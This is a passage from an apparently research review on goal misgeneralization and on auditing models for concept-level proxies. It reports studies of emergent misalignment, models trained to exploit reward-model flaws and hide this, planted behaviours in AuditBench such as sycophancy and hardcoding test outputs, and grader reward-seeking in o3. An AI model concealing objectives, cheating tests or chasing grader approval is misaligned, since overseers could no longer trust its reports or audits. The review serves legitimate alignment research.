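Adding ordinary good examples to the training data hid most of the misalignment until the user mentioned something medical. Good examples that contained the copied sentences removed most of this effect, and the model still gave bad medical advice on request. The results for legal and security advice were similar. A model can therefore learn a mostly narrow solution if the data separate the context from the request, just as CoinRun agents learned to look for the coin when it was moved in a few training levels. Mai and Kaczér studied only one model, and their test sentences came from the same subjects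 as the copied ones.

The condition that a model learns can also be less meaningful than "medicine" or "code". Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler experiment with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the models gave Hitler's name almost every time with this prompt, but rarely or never without any such instruction. They also gave his name at substantial rates after the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". After "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate varied from 0% to 90% between random seeds.

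The model understands the word "never", but it still responded to the wording around that word. Its representation of Hitler was semantic, but the cue that activated this representation was closer to a pattern of words. The trigger for a learned behaviour can therefore be hard to guess even when a rich representation makes the behaviour's content easy to name, so audits that rely on standard questions may miss it.

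### Consistency and further training

Even without triggers, fine-tuned models don't behave like one consistent character. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and asked each model 350 questions ten times. They also showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled.

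Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description of themselves at least 96% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the aligned one, although they gave at least one harmful answer to 65% (insecure code), 97% (security) and 92% (legal) of the questions. When the insecure-code model had to pick its own answer from a pair, it chose correctly 97% of the time if its answer was harmless but 14% of the time if it was harmful. The description "malicious assistant" predicts what these models do better than it predicts how they describe themselves.

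Every model answered some questions harmfully in one run but not in another. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning also makes models less consistent when they answer the same question while playing a given character. Domingues and colleagues found that models with identical misalignment rates on the eight standard questions often misbehaved in different ways, with deception varying the most. A single label such as "misaligned" therefore covers several patterns of behaviour.

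Further training can reverse much of the effect. After Dubiński and colleagues trained their insecure-code version of GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of good chat, it gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. Adding the instruction about Python strings raised the rate about tenfold, to 0.41%, which is still far below the 22.3% they found when they mixed good and bad data from the start.

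In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that an even faster apparent recovery mostly disappeared when they matched the lengths of the safe and risky answers. They first trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign it, and it appeared to resist the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and with their lengths matched, the model could become misaligned again.

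*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that further training on one skill reduced misalignment only in models whose earlier fine-tuning had damaged that skill. This is easier to explain if some of the misbehaviour comes from lost abilities than if it all comes from a new goal.

These results don't suggest that a broad concept is especially hard to remove. Brown and Young's maze agents kept their old preferences through a second stage of training that didn't penalise those preferences, whereas training on good chat examples directly discourages misaligned answers.

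### Whether a persona is a goal

In this research, a persona is a consistent character that a model's answers express. It is broader than a goal because it includes style, opinions and habits as well as aims. A model can write like a power-seeking villain without itself trying to bring anything about.

A model that reliably gives harmful advice could count as pursuing harm under Shah and colleagues' weak definition, because an observer can view it as doing that task well. Ngo and colleagues' stronger definition requires the model to choose its answers by predicting their consequences, and answers to isolated questions can't establish that it does. Gupta and colleagues list several processes that can produce the same behaviour, including confusion about instructions, role-play, habits that training rewarded, and a real internal goal.

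Ward and colleagues' test for intention suggests an experiment that could distinguish between some of these explanations. Suppose a user tells the model that they always do the opposite of what it advises. A model that has the goal of harming this user should start giving good advice, while a model that only writes what a malicious assistant would write should keep giving bad advice. Researchers would first have to check that the model understood the arrangement. They would also have to compare its answers with the original model's, because good advice could also mean that the malicious persona had not appeared.

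## Ways of detecting a concept-level proxy

A concept-level proxy could be harder to notice than a pixel-level one because the agent looks purposeful. An observer with one sensible explanation for its behaviour has little reason to look for another. But once someone suspects a proxy, having a name for it should make it easier to find.

Some earlier cases fit the first claim. Observers could easily have concluded that the maze agents preferred yellow, and the importance maps for Pong suggested that the agents were watching the ball. But the agents in both cases were trained from pixels, so people can settle on a wrong explanation whatever the agent perceives. No study seems to have compared how long people take to notice each kind of proxy.

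### From a name to a test

Once investigators can name a proxy, they can usually see how to design a test that separates it from the intended goal. For example, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, on grid mazes presented as text. The model had to reach a goal square, and in some mazes it needed a key to open a door on the way. To find out whether keys attracted the model even when they were useless, the researchers removed the door and left the key.

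The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. When one of two equally short routes passed a key, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suggest the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the attraction came from a concept the model already had, since nobody had trained it on these mazes. It still reached the goal in 98.9% of the mazes without a door, so its success rate would barely have revealed the problem.

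Without a hypothesis, an investigator doesn't know what to change. Suppose 20 features of a game, such as the coin's position, never varied in training, and each has one alternative setting. Changing them one at a time takes 20 tests, but trying every combination takes over a million. If the proxy is a pattern of pixel values that nobody would think to list as a feature, even testing every combination might not isolate it.

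If people can read a policy, they may be able to form the hypothesis from it. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a decision tree that learned to cross a grid in which the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. Reading the tree suggested that the agent would not cope with the goal and lava in other positions. When the researchers moved both, the agent got stuck. They call this goal misgeneralization, but Langosco and colleagues would class getting stuck as a capability failure, so the tree revealed a weakness but not a wrong goal.

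### Searching for levels where the agent does badly

A program can also search for separating levels without knowing what the proxy is. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, an adversary chooses the training levels and favours those where the agent has the most room to improve. If *V*(*π*, *θ*) is the average return of policy *π* in level *θ*, the policy's regret in that level is

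max<sub>*π*′</sub> *V*(*π*′, *θ*) − *V*(*π*, *θ*),

or the best possible return minus the return the policy actually gets.

Suppose a mouse trains in 100 mazes, the cheese is in the corner in 99 of them, and finding it earns 1 point. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, and one that always finds the cheese averages 1. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible, it could produce either mouse. More generally, if the proxy and the goal require different behavior in a share *α* of training levels, and training stops within *ε* of the best average return, a policy that always pursues the proxy can be good enough whenever *α* ≤ *ε*. An adversary that picks the mazes with the highest regret, meaning the gap between the mouse's score and the best possible score, would keep choosing the maze where the cheese isn't in the corner until the mouse learned to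 go to the cheese.

The researchers tested this in three grid games: one with cheese usually in a corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of separating levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Standard training, which draws levels at random, misgeneralised in the corner and key games until about 10% of levels were separating. In the dish game, about 1% was enough. Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels had already greatly reduced the failure there, so the threshold depends on the game.

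One adversary, called robust prioritized level replay, stored and reused the levels with the highest estimated regret. A more advanced one, ACCEL, also made small changes to stored levels. When 1% of the levels in the corner game were separating levels, all the adversarial methods avoided misgeneralization. With exact regret calculations, ACCEL did well in all three games even when only 1 level in 100,000 was separating.

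Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible return in every level, which the researchers found with an algorithm that solved these simple games. The practical alternative was the highest return the agent had ever achieved in the level. In the game of keys and chests, this estimate was often too low for separating levels, where chests were scarce and agents rarely achieved a high return by luck. The adversary then underestimated how much the agent could learn from those levels, and ACCEL did worse than standard training.

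The adversary also depends on the levels available to it. When separating levels were extremely rare, the replay method seldom had one to store. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one. When the researchers allowed changes that could, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even when the original levels included no separating ones. In CoinRun, someone would have to let the adversary move the coin, but they wouldn't have to suspect that the coin's position mattered.

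An agent may have high regret on a level because it pursued a proxy or because the level was too hard, and an investigator has to look at the levels to tell which. A concept-level proxy should be easier to identify this way. If the agent does badly whenever the cheese is away from the corner, a person can see the pattern and name the proxy.

### Choosing between two goals

Armstrong and colleagues tried earlier to correct the CoinRun agent with a method called concept extrapolation. Their agent explored 50 levels with misplaced coins for 50 steps each, without receiving any reward. An algorithm then compared images from these levels with the training data and produced two possible reward functions that agreed in training but differed in the new levels. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end of the level and the other to getting the coin.

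The researchers could show a person one high-scoring image for each reward function and ask them to pick the right one, which provides one bit of information. After further training with the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. An agent that pursued the average of the two functions, without a human choice, got it in 65.42%.

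The human could choose easily because "coin" and "end of the level" are concepts that a person can recognise in an image. If the two functions had differed only in how they weighted the red channel, the images might not have helped. The method also assumes that one of the candidates is the intended goal. Armstrong and colleagues tested it in only one game, and the algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers cannot easily check how it generates candidates.

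### What attribution maps show

In 2020, *Understanding RL Vision* studied how a CoinRun network estimated its chance of completing a level. It used attribution maps, which, like the importance maps for Pong, highlight influential parts of an image. The researchers grouped one layer's activity into a few features and showed each in its own colour on the screen, so a viewer could see which objects raised or lowered the estimate.

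The maps helped explain some mistakes. At one point, the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall for a coin. At another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching player for a buzzsaw.

The researchers checked what they had learned from the maps by editing the network's weights to make it blind to buzzsaws. The share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other losses hardly changed. But when they instead made buzzsaws invisible on the screen, the original network lost 32.20% of levels to them, so it must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws that the edit missed.

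A map alone can't show how the agent uses a feature. The coin and the wall appear together at the end of an ordinary CoinRun level, and a map may highlight both. The agent could be heading for either one, or using one to find the other. A map of the critic's estimate is further limited because the critic doesn't choose the agent's moves.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used saliency maps to explain the behaviour of game-playing agents and found that many of the explanations were subjective and impossible to disprove. To test such explanations in Atari games, they changed the game and checked whether the agent responded as the explanation implied. They concluded that saliency maps are better for exploring possible explanations than for establishing them.

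Attribution maps may also be least useful where proxies are most likely. In *Understanding RL Vision*, two researchers judged whether the features of networks trained on different numbers of levels made sense. On average, they could interpret about 20% of the features after training on 100 levels and 84% after training on 100,000. They could partly guess which networks had trained on few levels, so the exact figures are uncertain. The network trained on 100 levels seemed to use background objects to track how much of the level was left, which an investigator looking for coins or enemies could easily have missed.

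### Reading and editing a target

Researchers can test whether a network uses a feature by changing that feature and seeing what the agent does. Mini and colleagues did this with the maze agent that usually reached the cheese but sometimes ignored it and headed for the top right corner. About halfway through, its network had 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly followed the layout of the maze. The researchers found the 11 channels that tracked the cheese by looking for grids with high values at the cheese's position.

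They first replaced the activations in these channels with ones from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was somewhere else. The channels therefore influenced the agent mainly by tracking the cheese, although they also had some other effect.

The researchers then set one of the 32,768 activations to a high value, at a position that corresponded to an empty square. The agent often went to that square and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for squares far from the path to the top right corner. To measure the effect, the researchers multiplied the probabilities of the *n* moves on the direct path to the chosen square and took the *n*th root:

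(*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*n*</sub>)<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

In 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked even better, so the network must have had other ways to track cheese.

Mini and colleagues describe these channels as representing a goal. The edits show that the network can use the same navigation skill to reach different places, which is more goal-like than a fixed habit of moving up and right. But moving the high activation is much like moving the cheese, because it changes where the network represents the cheese as being without showing why the agent pursues it.

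Another experiment supports this narrower interpretation. The researchers calculated the difference between the agent's activations with and without cheese in the maze. When they subtracted this difference, the agent became less likely to pursue cheese and often behaved as if the cheese weren't there. Adding it did not make the agent more likely to pursue cheese, as we would expect if the difference represented how strongly the agent was drawn to cheese.

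Bush and colleagues edited an agent's plans in Sokoban. Their linear probes had learned a vector *w*<sub>*k*</sub> for each possible plan for a square, such as "push a box left from here" or "never step here". To change the plan, they added the vector to the activations *g* for that square:

*g*′ = *g* + *w*<sub>*k*</sub>.

The experiment used 400 levels that each had a short and a long solution. The edits marked the short route as unused and pointed the agent towards the long one. When the routes differed in how the agent walked, it took the long route in 90–99% of levels, depending on which layer was edited. When they differed in how it pushed a box, it took the long route in 56–81%. Random vectors of similar size succeeded 4–34% of the time. Both routes solved the puzzle, so the edits changed the agent's plan rather than its goal.

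A language model was harder to redirect. In the study with the useless key, a probe with a hidden layer identified the contents of each square of an ordinary maze from GPT-OSS-20B's activations with about 70% accuracy. On 11 × 11 mazes, its accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 39% for a linear probe. The researchers then replaced the model's activations with those from a maze where the agent or goal was in another place. In these preliminary tests, the model's choices changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once. A small edit to a representation may therefore not control behaviour, even if a probe can read that representation.

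The probes still helped distinguish wrong goals from mistaken perception. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the maze had matched what the probe decoded. Many of its errors may therefore have come from an inaccurate map of the maze rather than a different goal. This percentage is only a rough guide because the probe blurred the positions of the agent and the goal.

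In all of these studies, the researchers knew which objects or plans to look for. Mini and colleagues could recognise the cheese channels because they knew where the cheese was, and Bush and colleagues had to choose their concepts before training the probes. These methods are good at checking a specific hypothesis but help less when researchers don't have one.

### The hidden-objective audit

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could discover an objective they had not been told about. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, networks that score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. The model first learned from invented documents describing about 50 such flaws. The documents claimed, for example, that reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate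 and to answers ending with film recommendations. Further training taught the model to exploit these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so.

"Do whatever reward models like" is a concept-level objective that connects habits with nothing else in common. To check that the model had learned more than a list of habits, the researchers left a few of the flaws out of the later training. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) repeated this test with Llama 3.3 70B and found that the model came to exploit the omitted flaws more as well, although it had only read about them and had not been trained to act on them.

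Four teams investigated the original model with methods that included behavioural tests, interpretability tools and searches of the training data. Three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without this access failed. The access was unusually helpful because the data included documents that described the flaws. By contrast, CoinRun's training levels always have the coin at the end, but nothing in them states that the agent has learned to go there.

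Some methods got information out of the model by taking it out of its usual role. Marks and colleagues had it write the user's next message instead of an answer, and 1.2% of samples contained information about the flaws. The figure was 11.4% when the model continued a text about the assistant in the third person. In the replication, both methods failed almost completely once the model had learned to resist questioning.

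Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues had more success with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into separate features, which people can often interpret. One feature was active both when the model exploited several flaws and when it read the documents about them, which suggests that the model had connected the habits internally. But the feature also responded to chemistry terms and other technical text, so investigators might not have recognised its significance. The replication could not test this because it had no teams of investigators.

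### Audits of many planted behaviours

*AuditBench* repeats this kind of audit with 56 models and an AI investigator in place of the human teams. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and has learned not to admit it. The investigator questions the model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then makes ten guesses at the behaviour. The audit succeeds if any guess is right. The table gives the success rates for some of the tools.

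| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model had to continue | 51.6% |
| Summaries from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Changes to the activations intended to make the model honest | 22.3% |

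The best tools used a second AI to write many prompts and did not look inside the model. Interpretability tools also helped in some cases. The investigator discovered one model's hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 with each of two tools that used varied prompts. These results suggest that looking inside a network is not always the best way to find a concept-level behaviour.

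How a model was trained also affected how easy its behaviour was to find. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that learned the behaviour from documents describing it and then had the weaker training against admitting it, but 22.2% for models that learned from examples of the behaviour and had the stronger training. A tool that works well on one planted objective may therefore do poorly on another.

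The audits provide some direct evidence that a plausible explanation can stop an investigation. One model became more enthusiastic as conversations went on. The investigator received summaries describing this pattern but mistook it for sycophancy, a tendency to please the user. When summaries from the other auditor mentioned possible self-preservation, the investigator often pursued that idea and missed behaviour it would usually have found. Attempts to make models honest caused a similar problem, because the models often admitted to faults they did not have.

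Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features related to programming problems and test formats. These were a useful clue, but the investigator didn't form the right hypothesis. It asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

### Proxies that nobody planted

An investigator in an auditing game knows there is something to find, and someone else knows what it is. Planted objectives may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning tends to alter a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, whereas a behaviour that develops in ordinary training could be more spread out.

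Researchers found the Pong agents' dependence on the enemy's paddle without having planted or suspected it, but they had a decision tree to read, and large language models have no equivalent. Nobody can calculate a success rate for such discoveries either, because nobody knows how many unexpected proxies investigators have missed.

An intermediate case is a proxy that researchers suspect but did not plant. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether OpenAI models had learned to pursue whatever their grader rewards. When a user asked one model for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

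Such examples are hard to interpret because a model may distrust claims in a prompt or assume that the user agrees with the grader. The researchers therefore fine-tuned two copies of each model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents implied that graders rewarded a particular coding style and that OpenAI's leadership preferred the alternative. For the other copy, they implied the reverse. The researchers then calculated

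grader gap = (rate of the style when graders reward it) − (rate of the style when leadership prefers it).

If the first copy used the style 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero. Mentioning a style might make the model use it more, but this should affect both copies about equally, so the effect should largely cancel out.

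The researchers applied the test to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and leadership, stayed fairly close to zero. In one honesty test, the model could complete its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Its belief about whether graders rewarded honesty or task completion made little difference to its honesty early in training, but affected it heavily late in training.

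The researchers also checked the method on models with known tendencies. One was an open model that others had trained to exploit its graders. For one coding style, its gap was 86 points, up from 33 before that training. So the method could detect a planted tendency as well as measure an unplanted one, but only because the researchers had already named the grader as a possible target.

This proxy also shows how a concept can make detection harder. A model that pursues what graders reward may do well on any test it recognises as graded, including tests of alignment. A proxy such as "high values in the red channel" wouldn't help a model do this, because it doesn't involve the concept of a test. Højmark and colleagues avoided the problem by changing what the model believed graders wanted, so its attempts to satisfy them revealed its dependence on them.
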